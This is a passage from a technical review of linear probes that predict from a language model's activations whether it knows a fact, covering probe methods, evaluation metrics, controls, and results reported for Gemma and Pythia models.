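A linear probe can fit noise if it has many weights and few examples. Brzezinka compared 84 names using vectors of 1,536 to 4,096 numbers, enough to fit almost any labelling of those names. Researchers therefore usually add a penalty for large weights. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tried eight penalty strengths from 0.0001 to 1,000 and chose one by cross-validation within the training data. They also rescaled every number in the vector to the same spread so that the penalty applied equally to each.

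The logistic loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. With enough training, the starting values and learning rate shouldn't matter. Tamoyan and colleagues gave each layer's probe a slightly different learning rate and stopped after three passes through the data, so some of the differences they found between layers could come from these settings.

### Difference of means, worked by hand

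The difference-of-means probe needs no repeated adjustment. Its direction is the mean known state minus the mean forgotten state, and its threshold lies at the midpoint m between the two means:

w = μ(known) − μ(forgotten)

score = w·(x − m).

Suppose each activation vector has only two numbers, and we have three known states, (3,1), (2,2) and (4,3), and three forgotten ones, (1,0), (0,1) and (2,2). The known mean is (3,2) and the forgotten mean is (1,1). The direction is the difference between them, (2,1), and the midpoint is (2,1.5). The state (3,1) differs from the midpoint by (1,−0.5), so its score is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 1.5.

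| State | Label | Score | σ(score) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,1) | Known | 1.5 | 0.82 | Known |
| (2,2) | Known | 0.5 | 0.62 | Known |
| (4,3) | Known | 5.5 | 0.996 | Known |
| (1,0) | Forgotten | −3.5 | 0.03 | Forgotten |
| (0,1) | Forgotten | −4.5 | 0.01 | Forgotten |
| (2,2) | Forgotten | 0.5 | 0.62 | Known (wrong) |

With a threshold of zero, the probe gets five of the six right, an accuracy of 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC comes from comparing each of the three known states with each of the three forgotten ones. The known state scores higher in eight of the nine pairs and ties in the other. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 8.5/9, or about 0.94.

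No probe could do better on these six states, because the vector (2,2) appears once with each label and any classifier has to give identical vectors the same score. More training or a larger network wouldn't help, since the vector doesn't contain the information that distinguishes the two facts.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also divide the score by the length of w, which is √5 in this example. This changes the scale but not the ranking, so the AUROC stays the same.

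### Which direction to use

Logistic regression is usually the better choice when the aim is to predict labels for similar data. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared probes for true and false statements. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine were the most accurate, difference of means did reasonably well, and a small neural network did worse than the top two.

The difference of means is better when labels are scarce or the direction itself matters. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that it performed robustly with as few as 160 trivia questions, and that 2,560 were enough to match the result from all 48,540.

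Logistic weights can be misleading as a description of how two classes differ. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, show that if another feature overlaps with the one of interest, logistic regression may tilt its direction to cancel the interference. They also describe a correction that makes the difference of means do the same, by multiplying it by the inverse of the covariance matrix within the classes. The two numbers in the example tend to rise together within each class, and the corrected direction is

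Σ⁻¹(2,1) = (3,0).

The second number now has a weight of zero, although it averages 2 for known states and 1 for forgotten ones. Logistic regression on the same six states gives a direction close to (2,1) under a strong penalty, and the direction turns towards (3,0) as the penalty weakens. The AUROC is 8.5/9 in every case, so we can't tell from a good score which direction best describes the difference between the classes.

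The same problem occurs in real models. Mehrafarin and Konstas took states from a model's written reasoning and used probes to predict whether copying each state into a prompt for an immediate answer would make that answer correct. They trained every probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. They then compared the two least similar versions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For logistic weights, the median similarity was 0.82 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B, even though any two versions shared three quarters of their training questions. For the difference of means, the median was 0.99.

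Marks and Tegmark found that difference-of-means probes generalised about as well as other probes, and that altering activations along their directions had more effect on the model's output. This makes the method attractive for experiments that test whether a model uses a signal.

### Separation scores and sparse autoencoders

Tamoyan and colleagues also report a separation score, which they adapted from Ferrando and colleagues:

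separation = share of known cases with a positive activation − share of forgotten cases with a positive activation.

A linear probe's activation is its score. In the example, all three known states and one of the three forgotten states have positive scores, so the separation is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Unlike AUROC, the separation depends on the threshold. If the bias were 4 higher, two forgotten states would have positive scores and the separation would fall to 1/3, but the AUROC would not change.

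Ferrando and colleagues designed the measure for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks an activation vector into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It calculates a list of feature activations a₁, a₂ and so on, which is longer than the original vector, and uses them to rebuild that vector:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + c,

where each d is a fixed direction and c is a constant vector. Its training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty for the number of active features. It uses no labels, so the training can't create a feature specifically to separate known facts from forgotten ones.

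Researchers use the labels only afterwards, to compute every feature's separation score and find the highest. Zero is a natural threshold because it distinguishes active features from inactive ones. Choosing the best of thousands of features inflates the score, much as choosing the best layer does, so researchers need to check the chosen feature on new data.

A feature may also work for only one category. Ferrando and colleagues therefore ranked features by their lowest separation score across players, films, cities and songs. A feature that scores 0.9 on three categories and 0.1 on the fourth ranks below one that scores 0.5 on all four. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens, since these were not specific to entities.

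### Accuracy, AUROC and uneven classes

Accuracy is hard to interpret when one label is much more common. Suppose a model has forgotten 820 of 1,000 facts and knows the other 180. The majority baseline, which labels every fact "forgotten", is right 82% of the time without using the activations. Now suppose a yes-or-no probe correctly labels 150 of the known facts but wrongly labels 164 of the forgotten ones as known.

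| Classifier | Known facts it recognises | Forgotten facts it marks as known | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "forgotten" | 0 of 180 | 0 of 820 | 82.0% | 0.50 |
| Yes-or-no probe | 150 of 180 | 164 of 820 | 80.6% | 0.82 |

The probe separates the classes fairly well but is less accurate than the baseline. AUROC shows this separation because it compares the scores of known facts with those of forgotten ones, regardless of how many there are of each. The baseline gives every fact the same score, so every comparison is a tie and its AUROC is 0.5. In a real example, the probe for Pythia 70M, the smallest model that Tamoyan and colleagues tested, has an accuracy of 0.822, the same as its baseline, and an AUROC of only 0.551. They call this baseline a "random baseline", but it appears to be the share of facts in the larger class, since random guessing between two labels would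 give an accuracy of about 0.5.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee useful predictions. The yes-or-no probe marks 314 facts as known, and more than half of them are actually forgotten.

A probe may also reach an AUROC above 0.5 through a shortcut, such as using the fact's category. For Gemma 2 2B, ranking Tamoyan and colleagues' facts only by how often the model knows facts in the same category gives an AUROC of about 0.67. A probe on this dataset should beat that figure before we conclude that it detects knowledge of particular facts.

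### Calibration

If a probe is well calibrated, about 70% of the facts it gives a 70% probability of being known are known. AUROC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on how the probe ranks the facts. In the worked example, the state (2,2) is known half the time, but the sigmoid of its score is 0.62. Multiplying the direction by ten would raise this to 0.99 without changing the AUROC.

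A difference-of-means score can't be read as a probability, which is one reason Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report only AUROC. Platt scaling is a common way to convert scores to probabilities, by fitting a sigmoid σ(A × score + B) to labelled examples. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses it with a support vector machine.

Logistic regression gives probabilities directly, but they can be wrong if the training data has an artificial mix of labels. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained on equal numbers of successes and failures, although only 17% of the LLaMA states were successes on average. For a task with that success rate, an output of 50% from an otherwise well-calibrated probe would mean a true probability of 17%. They avoid this problem by scoring the probe with AUROC, but a system that withholds answers below a certain probability would have to correct for it.

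### Confidence intervals

The probe's results on facts about the same entity are correlated. If it wrongly classifies *Inception* as an unfamiliar film, it may get all four facts about the film wrong. A confidence interval calculated as if these were four independent results will be too narrow.

The solution is to resample entities instead of prompts. Researchers draw entities at random with replacement until they have as many as in the original test set, keep all the facts about each, and recalculate the AUROC. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the AUROCs as the interval. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses 10,000 resamples of this kind and warns that resampling correlated rows reproduces the error that resampling is supposed to fix.

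Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives an approximation for the size of the error. If each entity has B facts and the correlation between results for the same entity is ρ, the variance increases by a factor of

1 + ρ(B − 1).

With four facts per entity and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.5, so the interval should be about 1.6 (√2.5) times as wide. In Anglin's simulations with about three texts per person and a correlation of only about 0.1, intervals from ordinary resampling contained the true value about 92% of the time instead of 95%. With about 30 texts per person, even resampling whole people gave intervals that were too narrow, and Anglin got better results by also resampling the texts within each person.

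Resampling can't measure the uncertainty in a probe's AUROC when the probe separates the data perfectly. Brzezinka reports an AUROC of 1.000 for one model, with an interval from 1.000 to 1.000, because every resample of perfectly separated data is also perfectly separated. The probe could still make mistakes on new names.

These intervals also treat the trained probe as fixed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) describes probes that detect whether a question is answerable, trained on ten different splits of the same data. Their performance on other datasets varied strongly from split to split, so it helps to refit the probe several times as well as resample the test set.

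### Control tasks with random labels

A probe can score well by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using ELMo, an older language model, and probes that identified parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared. These labels followed no linguistic rule, so the probe could learn them only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

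| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the network is much better at memorising, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. The linear probe also memorised a good deal, since it chose the right label 71% of the time when there were 45 to choose from.

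The equivalent control task for facts would give each entity one random label, shared by all its facts. The best possible score would depend on how the data is split. A random split of Tamoyan and colleagues' facts puts almost every entity in both the training and test sets, so a probe that perfectly memorised the entities' labels could score nearly 99%. If each entity were in only one set, no probe could beat chance. If every prompt had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new prompts, so the control would not measure memorisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes control tasks more loosely, as random labels for inputs, which does not rule out this design.

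Researchers can also design a control for a particular shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas suspected that a state's position in the written reasoning predicted success, so they shuffled the labels among states at the same position. This preserved the success rate at each position but removed any other link between the states and the labels. The control probes had an average AUROC of 0.55 for LLaMA, compared with 0.84 for the real probes, so position explains little of the result. Shuffling known and forgotten labels within each category and relation would also test the shortcuts in Tamoyan and colleagues' data.

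*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's control task is quite unlike real language because its ideal solution is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and low selectivity may partly reflect how easy it is to identify individual words from the activations.

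Random labels also show how much choosing the best layer can raise the AUROC by chance. Brzezinka shuffled the labels of the 84 names 1,000 times and selected the best layer again each time. Although there was nothing to detect, 5% of these runs had an AUROC above a threshold that ranged from 0.72 to 0.74 across models. These values are high partly because Brzezinka reversed the probe's direction when the AUROC was below 0.5, so that 0.4 became 0.6. An AUROC of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence of any signal in a small study that selects layers this way.

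## Results for single facts in Gemma and Pythia models

Tamoyan and colleagues trained probes on two Gemma 2 models (2 and 9 billion parameters) and four Pythia models (70 million to 12 billion). The facts came from Wikidata, a database of structured facts, and covered football players, films, cities and songs. For each model, they labelled the facts by that model's own token rankings, trained a probe on each layer and tested it on the 30% of facts they had held out. They report that results hardly varied across three random seeds.

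### Scores on held-out facts

| Model | AUROC | Accuracy | Majority baseline | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.896 | 0.820 | 0.509 | 0.311 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.903 | 0.829 | 0.564 | 0.265 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.551 | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.000 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.803 | 0.028 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.857 | 0.827 | 0.746 | 0.081 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.846 | 0.794 | 0.674 | 0.120 |

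In both Gemma models, the probes score a known fact higher than a forgotten one about nine times in ten. This is much better than ranking the facts by category, which would give an AUROC of about 0.67 for Gemma 2 2B. For Pythia 12B, the probe reaches an AUROC of 0.846, while ranking by category would reach about 0.71, assuming the model knows about 2,850 of the film facts. So the probes detect something more specific than films being easier than songs.

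It is less clear that the probes detect anything about single facts. A classifier that gave all of an entity's facts the same label, whichever was more common for that entity, might do as well as the Gemma 2 2B probe. For about half of the entities, all the facts share one label, so the classifier would get every fact right. Each entity has four facts, so for the rest it would get half or three quarters right, depending on whether the labels split two to two or three to one. Its overall accuracy would be between 75% and 87%, and the probe's is 82%. No real probe would judge entities this perfectly, but the overall score alone can't rule out that the probe detects only something about the entity. A score for the entities with mixed labels would be much more informative, but the paper doesn't give one.

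The probe for the smallest Pythia model learnt very little beyond how common each label is. Its loss is 0.465, and a probe that ignored the activations and gave every fact the same 17.8% chance of being known would have a loss of 0.468.

Tamoyan and colleagues don't state which layer or layers the figures in their results table come from. The standard deviations for accuracy and AUROC are as high as 0.06. They can't come from the random seeds if the seeds made hardly any difference, so they probably describe the spread across layers. The main figures may come from the best layer, since the accuracy of 0.820 for Gemma 2 2B matches the peak described in the text, but they could also be averages over layers.

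The gap between the two families is also hard to interpret. Gemma 2 2B has a higher AUROC than Pythia 12B despite being a sixth of the size, but it was trained on far more text, about 2 trillion tokens compared with 300 billion for Pythia, according to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026). The labels also differ, because Gemma's vocabulary is about five times as large as Pythia's, so a correct token has to rank higher relative to vocabulary size to count as known.

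### Where in the network the signal appears

In Gemma 2 2B, probe accuracy rises sharply over the first few layers, levels off around layer 5 of 26, and drops slightly in the last three. In Pythia 12B, accuracy climbs more slowly and keeps rising through most of the network.

The early plateau in Gemma makes it unlikely that the probe just detects the answer. In the GPT models that Geva and colleagues studied, the correct attribute reached the last token only in the upper layers. If Gemma works similarly, the probe succeeds well before the model retrieves "Christopher". But we would also expect an early signal if the probe mainly detects familiar names, since attention can copy a sign of familiarity from the name in a single early layer.

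The small drop at the end may occur because the last layers devote more of the vector to the particular next token, while the probe has to find some property that known facts share. The labels depend on logits that the model calculates from the final layer's vector, but the relevant logit is different for each fact. The label depends on the rank of "Christopher" for one prompt and the rank of "France" for another, and a probe with a single set of weights can't look up a different token each time.

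Tamoyan and colleagues also looked for the signal with sparse autoencoders. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders trained on every layer of the two Gemma models, and took the five features with the highest separation scores in each layer. Features that were more active for known facts separated the classes best around layers 6 to 14 of Gemma 2 2B. Features that were more active for forgotten facts had lower and more variable scores. The features that worked for all four categories were mainly in the middle and final layers.

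The linear probe's separation scores followed a pattern across layers similar to that of the autoencoder features. Tamoyan and colleagues concluded that the two methods locate the signal similarly, and used only linear probes from then on because they are easier to apply to many models. However, the comparison is based on plots of separation scores. The paper gives no accuracy or AUROC for the autoencoder features and doesn't measure whether the probe's direction resembles any feature's direction. Two classifiers can score highest in the same layers while responding to different things, such as a film's fame and the model's knowledge of its director.

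The autoencoders have separate features for known and forgotten facts, and the "forgotten" features are weaker. This suggests that Gemma's activations mark known facts more distinctly than forgotten ones. A linear probe can't show this difference because it has a single score, so its separation for forgotten facts is always the negative of its separation for known facts.

### Changing the prompt

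To check how robust the signal is, the researchers trained probes on the usual Gemma 2 2B prompts and tested them on altered versions.

| Change to the test prompt | Accuracy | AUROC | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.820 | 0.896 | 0.397 |
| Single quotation marks around the name | 0.802 | 0.882 | 0.431 |
| Double quotation marks around the name | 0.797 | 0.877 | 0.448 |
| Unrelated sentence first | 0.791 | 0.871 | 0.458 |
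| Matching question first | 0.756 | 0.856 | 0.520 |
| Examples about different entities first | 0.753 | 0.845 | 0.538 |
| Examples about the same entity first | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.708 |

Quotation marks and an irrelevant sentence about a cat that hides from thunder have little effect on accuracy. A matching question, such as "Who is the director of the movie Inception?", lowers accuracy about twice as much as the cat sentence even though the question is shorter, so the content of the added text evidently matters more than its length.

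Accuracy falls most, to 0.650, when the added examples are about the same entity, such as "The release year of the movie Inception is 2010" before the prompt about the director. A classifier could achieve that accuracy on this dataset from the category alone. Tamoyan and colleagues suggest that the extra text dilutes the signal. This doesn't explain why examples about other entities, which should be about as long, lower accuracy much less.

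Part of the drop comes from the threshold. The probe's loss was 0.708, which is worse than the 0.693 it would get by giving every fact a 50% chance. Its AUROC was still 0.771, so it ranked known facts above forgotten ones fairly well. If the scores of known and forgotten facts form two bell curves of equal width, a better threshold would raise the accuracy to about 0.70. One possible cause is that reading several facts about *Inception* makes any film look familiar, which would push all the scores towards "known". The share of facts that the probe labelled known would help to test this, but the paper doesn't report it.

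The rest of the drop could mean that the probe has failed, or that the model's recall has changed. Examples can help a model retrieve a fact by showing it the expected type of answer or by giving related information. Three examples about *Inception* would include nearly everything else the dataset contains about the film. Some facts that were forgotten under the plain prompt may become known, and some known facts may become forgotten. If the researchers kept the original labels, a probe that correctly detected these changes would be marked wrong.

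The paper doesn't state whether they recomputed the labels. It gives no new majority baseline for the altered prompts, which would be necessary if the proportion of known facts had changed, so they may well have kept the old ones. In that case, we can estimate how many labels would have to be out of date to account for the whole drop. Suppose the probe is still right 82% of the time about what the model can recall now, whether or not a fact's status has changed, and a share c of the facts has changed status. Its accuracy on the old labels would be

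0.82 × (1 − c) + 0.18 × c = 0.82 − 0.64c.

An accuracy of 0.650 corresponds to c = 27%. For the matching question and for examples about other entities, c would be about 10%. A change of 10% seems plausible, given how much wording affects recall. The 27% is harder to judge without data, but adding three facts about the same film changes a one-line prompt a lot.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) offers some evidence that context can change both a model's answers and a probe's output. Gemma 3 27B answered 99.0% of general factual questions correctly with no context, but only 11.8% after a context about "opposite day". After a conversation about whether AI is conscious, its accuracy on that subject fell from 86.4% to 36.4%, and a linear measure of factuality scored non-factual answers higher than factual ones. These contexts are much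 stranger than three facts about a film, so we can't infer from them how many labels changed in the Gemma 2 2B experiment. But they show that we shouldn't assume the model's recall stays the same when we change its prompt.

Researchers could settle the question by relabelling every fact under each altered prompt. If the old probe predicts the new labels for the facts whose status has changed, it is tracking current recall. If it does badly even on facts whose status stayed the same, its direction or threshold doesn't carry over to the altered prompts. Training a new probe on those prompts would show whether the information is still present in another form.

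### Does the signal grow with model size?

Tamoyan and colleagues report that the gain over the baseline rises with every increase in Pythia's size, and infer that larger models develop more robust representations of self-awareness. But elsewhere in the paper they observe that more parameters don't consistently improve the probes, and conclude that a model needs to reach a minimum size but that the signal isn't proportional to size after that.

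The cautious version fits the data better. Raw accuracy doesn't rise with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, it is 0.822, 0.831, 0.827 and 0.794. The gain over the majority baseline grows because the baseline falls, from 0.822 in the smallest model to 0.674 in the largest. "Forgotten" is the more common label in all four Pythia models, but larger models know more facts, so always answering "forgotten" is correct less often.

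A probe that was equally good in every model would show the same rise in gain. Suppose again that the scores of known and forgotten facts form two bell curves of equal width, spaced to give an AUROC of 0.85 in every model. The best threshold and the accuracy then depend on how common known facts are. When known facts are rare, the best threshold for predicting "known" is very high, so the probe's predictions rarely differ from the baseline's.

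| Model | Facts labelled known | Reported gain | Gain expected at a constant AUROC of 0.85 | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 19.7% | 0.028 | 0.044 | 26% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 25.4% | 0.081 | 0.074 | 30% |
| Pythia 12B | 32.6% | 0.120 | 0.120 | 27% |

The constant probe reproduces most of the reported trend. The last column compares each probe's test loss with that of a classifier that uses only the label frequencies. This measure is also roughly flat across the three models, and AUROC varies by only 0.015. Raw accuracy falls at 12B, but the labels there are more evenly split and therefore harder to guess, so the fall doesn't mean that the signal weakens.

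The gain over the baseline is larger on the test data than on the training data only for Pythia 12B, at 0.120 compared with 0.111. The paper nevertheless reports that test accuracy benefits more from size than training accuracy, and takes this as a sign that features in larger models generalise better. The probe for Pythia 12B is slightly less accurate on the test data (0.794) than on the training data (0.798). Its test gain is higher because the test set contains fewer forgotten facts, which lowers the baseline.

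The gain is also a poor measure of whether small models have any signal. With Pythia 70M's baseline of 0.822, even a probe with an AUROC of 0.65 would gain less than 0.001 in accuracy under the bell-curve assumption. The AUROC of 0.551 is better evidence that this model has little signal to detect. The next model tested has 1.4 billion parameters, so the change occurs somewhere between 70 million and 1.4 billion.

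The larger models' higher share of known facts agrees with other work on scale. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested how well models recalled scholarly references and found that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve in a combination of model size and how often the topic appears in training data. The curve explained about 60% of the variance across 16 models. Larger models improved mostly by recalling less cited work. If the same applies to films and players, the facts Pythia 12B knows include more obscure entities than those Pythia 1.4B knows, which may make the larger model's probe task harder. AUROC could then stay flat even if the signal improves with scale. It could also stay flat because the familiarity signal is already close to its limit in small models, as Brzezinka found in models from 1.5 billion parameters up.

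No one appears to have repeated the experiment with the same facts and labels, but Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) later tested several of the missing model sizes in *Detection Without Correction*. They asked seven models 500 trivia questions, marked each greedy answer right or wrong, and trained linear probes on the residual stream before and during the answer.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | AUROC before the answer |
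|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 13.2% | 0.619 |
| Pythia 160M | 9.6% | 0.481 |
| Pythia 410M | 21.0% | 0.631 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 33.3% | 0.663 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 29.3% | 0.658 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 43.8% | 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.1% | 0.630 |

Within the Pythia family, the score rises between 160 and 410 million parameters and shows no clear growth after that. But the sample is small. Pythia 160M answered only about 48 questions correctly, so the standard error of its AUROC is about 0.04. The difference between the 1.4B and 6.9B models is about 1.6 standard errors. Roy and colleagues conclude that models below 400 million parameters have no reliable signal. GPT-2 Small doesn't fit this well, because its AUROC of 0.619 is close to that of Qwen2.5 7B, a model 60 times as large.

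The scores are also much lower than the 0.84 to 0.86 in Tamoyan and colleagues' larger Pythia models. Roy and colleagues had about 400 training questions for each probe, while Tamoyan and colleagues had some 10,000 facts, and the smaller number would reduce the scores. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised AUROC by only about 1%, so using linear probes wasn't the main limit. Differences between the tasks probably explain the rest of the gap. Tamoyan and colleagues' facts fall into four categories with very different success rates and come in groups of four about the same entity, unlike the trivia questions. Their criterion, a rank in the top 500, is also less strict than a correct answer.

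One of their results may also be a technical error. In Pythia 410M, the best layer before the answer was the embedding layer, with an AUROC of 0.631. The vector in that layer depends only on the last token of the prompt, so the score would have to come from differences in that token or from a fault in how the software extracted the activations. Roy and colleagues say they can't rule out an artefact. Without this result, their evidence that the signal begins around 400 million parameters would be even weaker.

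### When the signal appears in training

EleutherAI, which developed Pythia, released copies of each model saved at many points in its training. Tamoyan and colleagues trained probes on copies of Pythia 1.4B saved 5,000 steps apart, from the untrained model to the final one at step 143,000. At step 0, probe accuracy equalled the baseline. The probes' accuracy on their own training data then rose quickly and levelled off, while test accuracy improved more gradually. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers on the training data and in the upper layers on the test data.

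The paper concludes that self-awareness appears very early in training and soon saturates. The first measurement after step 0 is at step 5,000, after about 10 billion of Pythia's 300 billion training tokens. The gradual rise in test accuracy doesn't fit well with quick saturation, since the curve that levelled off early was for the probes' training data.

The interpretation again depends on whether the researchers recomputed the labels for each saved model, which they don't report. An untrained model ranks tokens more or less at random, so a correct token would land in the top 500 about 1% of the time and in the bottom 30% about 30% of the time. With recomputed labels, at least 97% of the labelled facts would count as forgotten at step 0, and the majority baseline would have to fall to about 80% by the end of training. The researchers describe only one baseline for their plots, which suggests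 that the labels came from the finished model.

If so, the experiment tests whether a half-trained model's activations predict what the finished model will know, which would be a much weaker finding than early self-awareness. A model probably learns to recognise famous films before it learns who directed them, and fame predicts well which facts it will eventually learn. A probe could then succeed at step 5,000 by detecting fame, even on facts that the model can't yet recall.

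*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) measures the start of training in more detail, using Pythia 6.9B. The model read a series of factual statements, and the researchers recorded how often it completed the last one correctly. Their probe predicted whether the preceding statements were true or false, so it did not measure the model's own ability to recall a fact.

| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUROC |
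|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.648 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.802 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 |

Here the signal begins between steps 1,000 and 3,000, when the model also begins to recall facts. At step 5,000, the AUROC is less than halfway from 0.5 to its final value, and it keeps improving for tens of thousands of steps. The measurements are noisy. The untrained model's AUROC was 0.383 when it should be close to 0.5, and the score dropped to 0.783 at step 130,000 before recovering. But the overall trend is large enough to suggest that this kind of signal starts early and develops slowly. Measuring only every 5,000 steps would miss its beginning.

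### Comparisons the experiments leave out

Tamoyan and colleagues compare their probes only with the majority baseline. Several other comparisons would help to show what the probes detect.

The simplest comparison would be with the model's output confidence. When the model reaches "is", before it writes anything, it calculates a probability for every possible first token. The highest of these probabilities is therefore available at the same time as the probe's score, and it needs no training. If it predicted the labels as well as the probe, the probe would add little practical value. When Roy and colleagues measured confidence over whole answers, it outperformed their probes in every model with 410 million parameters or more.

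A classifier given only the text of the prompt could use the entity's name as well as the category and relation. It could learn, for instance, that a model is likely to know facts about films with English titles. Adding a measure of fame, such as the number of visits to an entity's Wikipedia page, would strengthen this baseline.

Neither comparison would show that the signal reflects what this particular model knows. To test that, researchers can train an external probe, which uses another model's activations to predict Gemma's successes. If Pythia's activations predicted those successes as accurately as Gemma's own, the probe on Gemma would be measuring how well known a fact is in general. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) found that a model's own activations predicted its successes better than another model's did on factual questions where the models disagreed.

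Finally, the paper reports no causal test. Tamoyan and colleagues suggest that the signal could be used to stop a model before it gives a wrong answer. An outside system could do this with any accurate probe by reading the score and blocking the answer. For the model to stop without an outside system, its later layers would have to respond to the signal. Testing that requires changing the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the model's answers change.

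## Testing the probe on new subjects, reasoning tasks and longer text

Tamoyan and colleagues tested their probes on new facts but kept the same four categories and prompt wording as in training. A probe could therefore still rely on which categories and relations the model is good at. These patterns often don't hold in a different dataset, so a probe that still works there is more likely to detect something general about the model's knowledge.

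Some patterns that go with true statements in one dataset go with false ones in another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a classifier trained only on the wording of true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y". Its accuracy on "smaller than" statements was 0%, presumably because statements starting with a big number tended to be true in the first dataset and false in the second. Marks and Tegmark's linear probes, also trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", were right 7% of the time for Llama 2 13B and 55% for Llama 2 70B. Neither probe is useful here, since guessing gives 50%. But the 13B model's probe behaved much like the wording classifier, while the 70B model's probe can't have relied only on the size of the first number.

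A probe that transfers to a new dataset may still rely on a shortcut that works in both datasets. For example, a probe that only detects how famous a subject is could transfer well between films, cities and politicians.

### From trivia to cities, birth years and medals

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated a difference-of-means direction from its activations on trivia questions, taken before it began its answer. They applied this direction unchanged to five other sets of questions, including GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems.

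They compared the probe with two baselines. The first was the model's stated confidence, which they asked it to give as a percentage. The second was a logistic regression classifier, trained on the trivia questions to predict which ones the language model would get right. Its input was the 3,072 numbers that an OpenAI embedding model produced for each question. This classifier isn't given the language model's activations, so it can only learn which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

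The ranges below cover the six models, and each gain is the probe's AUROC minus that of the better baseline.

| Test questions | Example | Probe AUROC | Gain over better baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | The name of the four holy books of Hinduism | 0.734 to 0.826 | −0.055 to +0.067 |
| Notable people | The year Thabo Mbeki was born | 0.680 to 0.825 | +0.057 to +0.116 |
| Cities | The country Hungerford is in | 0.732 to 0.880 | +0.069 to +0.216 |
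| Olympic medals | The winner of men's team gymnastics in 1948 | 0.586 to 0.770 | −0.036 to +0.105 |
| Simple arithmetic | 5 plus 2 | 0.782 to 0.858 | −0.078 to +0.348 |
| GSM8K | Clips sold in April and May | 0.499 to 0.601 | −0.099 to +0.020 |

The figures above come from the paper's table of results. The paper's text gives larger gains for people (10 to 22 points, where a point is 0.01) and somewhat different ones for cities (5 to 18) and medals (4 to 15). In the table, the probe beats both baselines for every model on people and cities, and for five of the six models on medals.

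On trivia, the embedding classifier had a higher AUROC than the probe for five of the six models, by about 0.05. A more flexible version, built from decision trees, beat the probe for all six but did worse than logistic regression on people, cities and medals. Both versions evidently learnt patterns specific to trivia. The probe's AUROC fell much less when the subject changed, and it was higher on cities than on trivia for five of the six models.

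Stated confidence was usually a weak predictor. For Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC on trivia, people, cities and medals was about 0.50, which is chance level. The exception was arithmetic in Llama 3.3 70B, where stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.835 for the probe. Arithmetic is a fairly easy test for a probe because the questions range from small sums to products such as 531 times 955. A probe could rank these well by detecting which calculations are hard for any model.

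A probe's ranking of answers transfers to new subjects better than its threshold does. For Ministral 8B, the trivia direction had an AUROC of 0.840 on cities, but its accuracy with a threshold set on trivia was 0.500, compared with 0.774 for a probe trained on the cities questions. The researchers seem to have given correct and incorrect answers equal weight in these figures, since accuracy on GSM8K is also almost exactly 0.500 for all six models despite their different success rates. If so, the transferred probe probably put nearly every city on the same side of the threshold. For Llama 3.3 70B, the trivia threshold worked almost as well on cities as retraining did (0.797 versus 0.808), but accuracy on medals dropped from 0.782 to 0.553. Using a probe to block answers on a new subject would therefore require some labelled examples from that subject to reset the threshold.

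How well a probe transfers also depends on its training data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a separate direction on each dataset. The directions from the narrower datasets were mostly close to perpendicular, although those for cities and people were more alike. The trivia direction transferred best overall, probably because trivia covers many subjects and so contains fewer patterns that predict success in only one subject.

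### Unprompted "I don't know" answers

Some of the models occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt asked for an answer in a fixed format. The probe scored these questions lower than questions the model answered incorrectly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction therefore also measures confidence, and that the model replies "I don't know" only when its confidence is very low.

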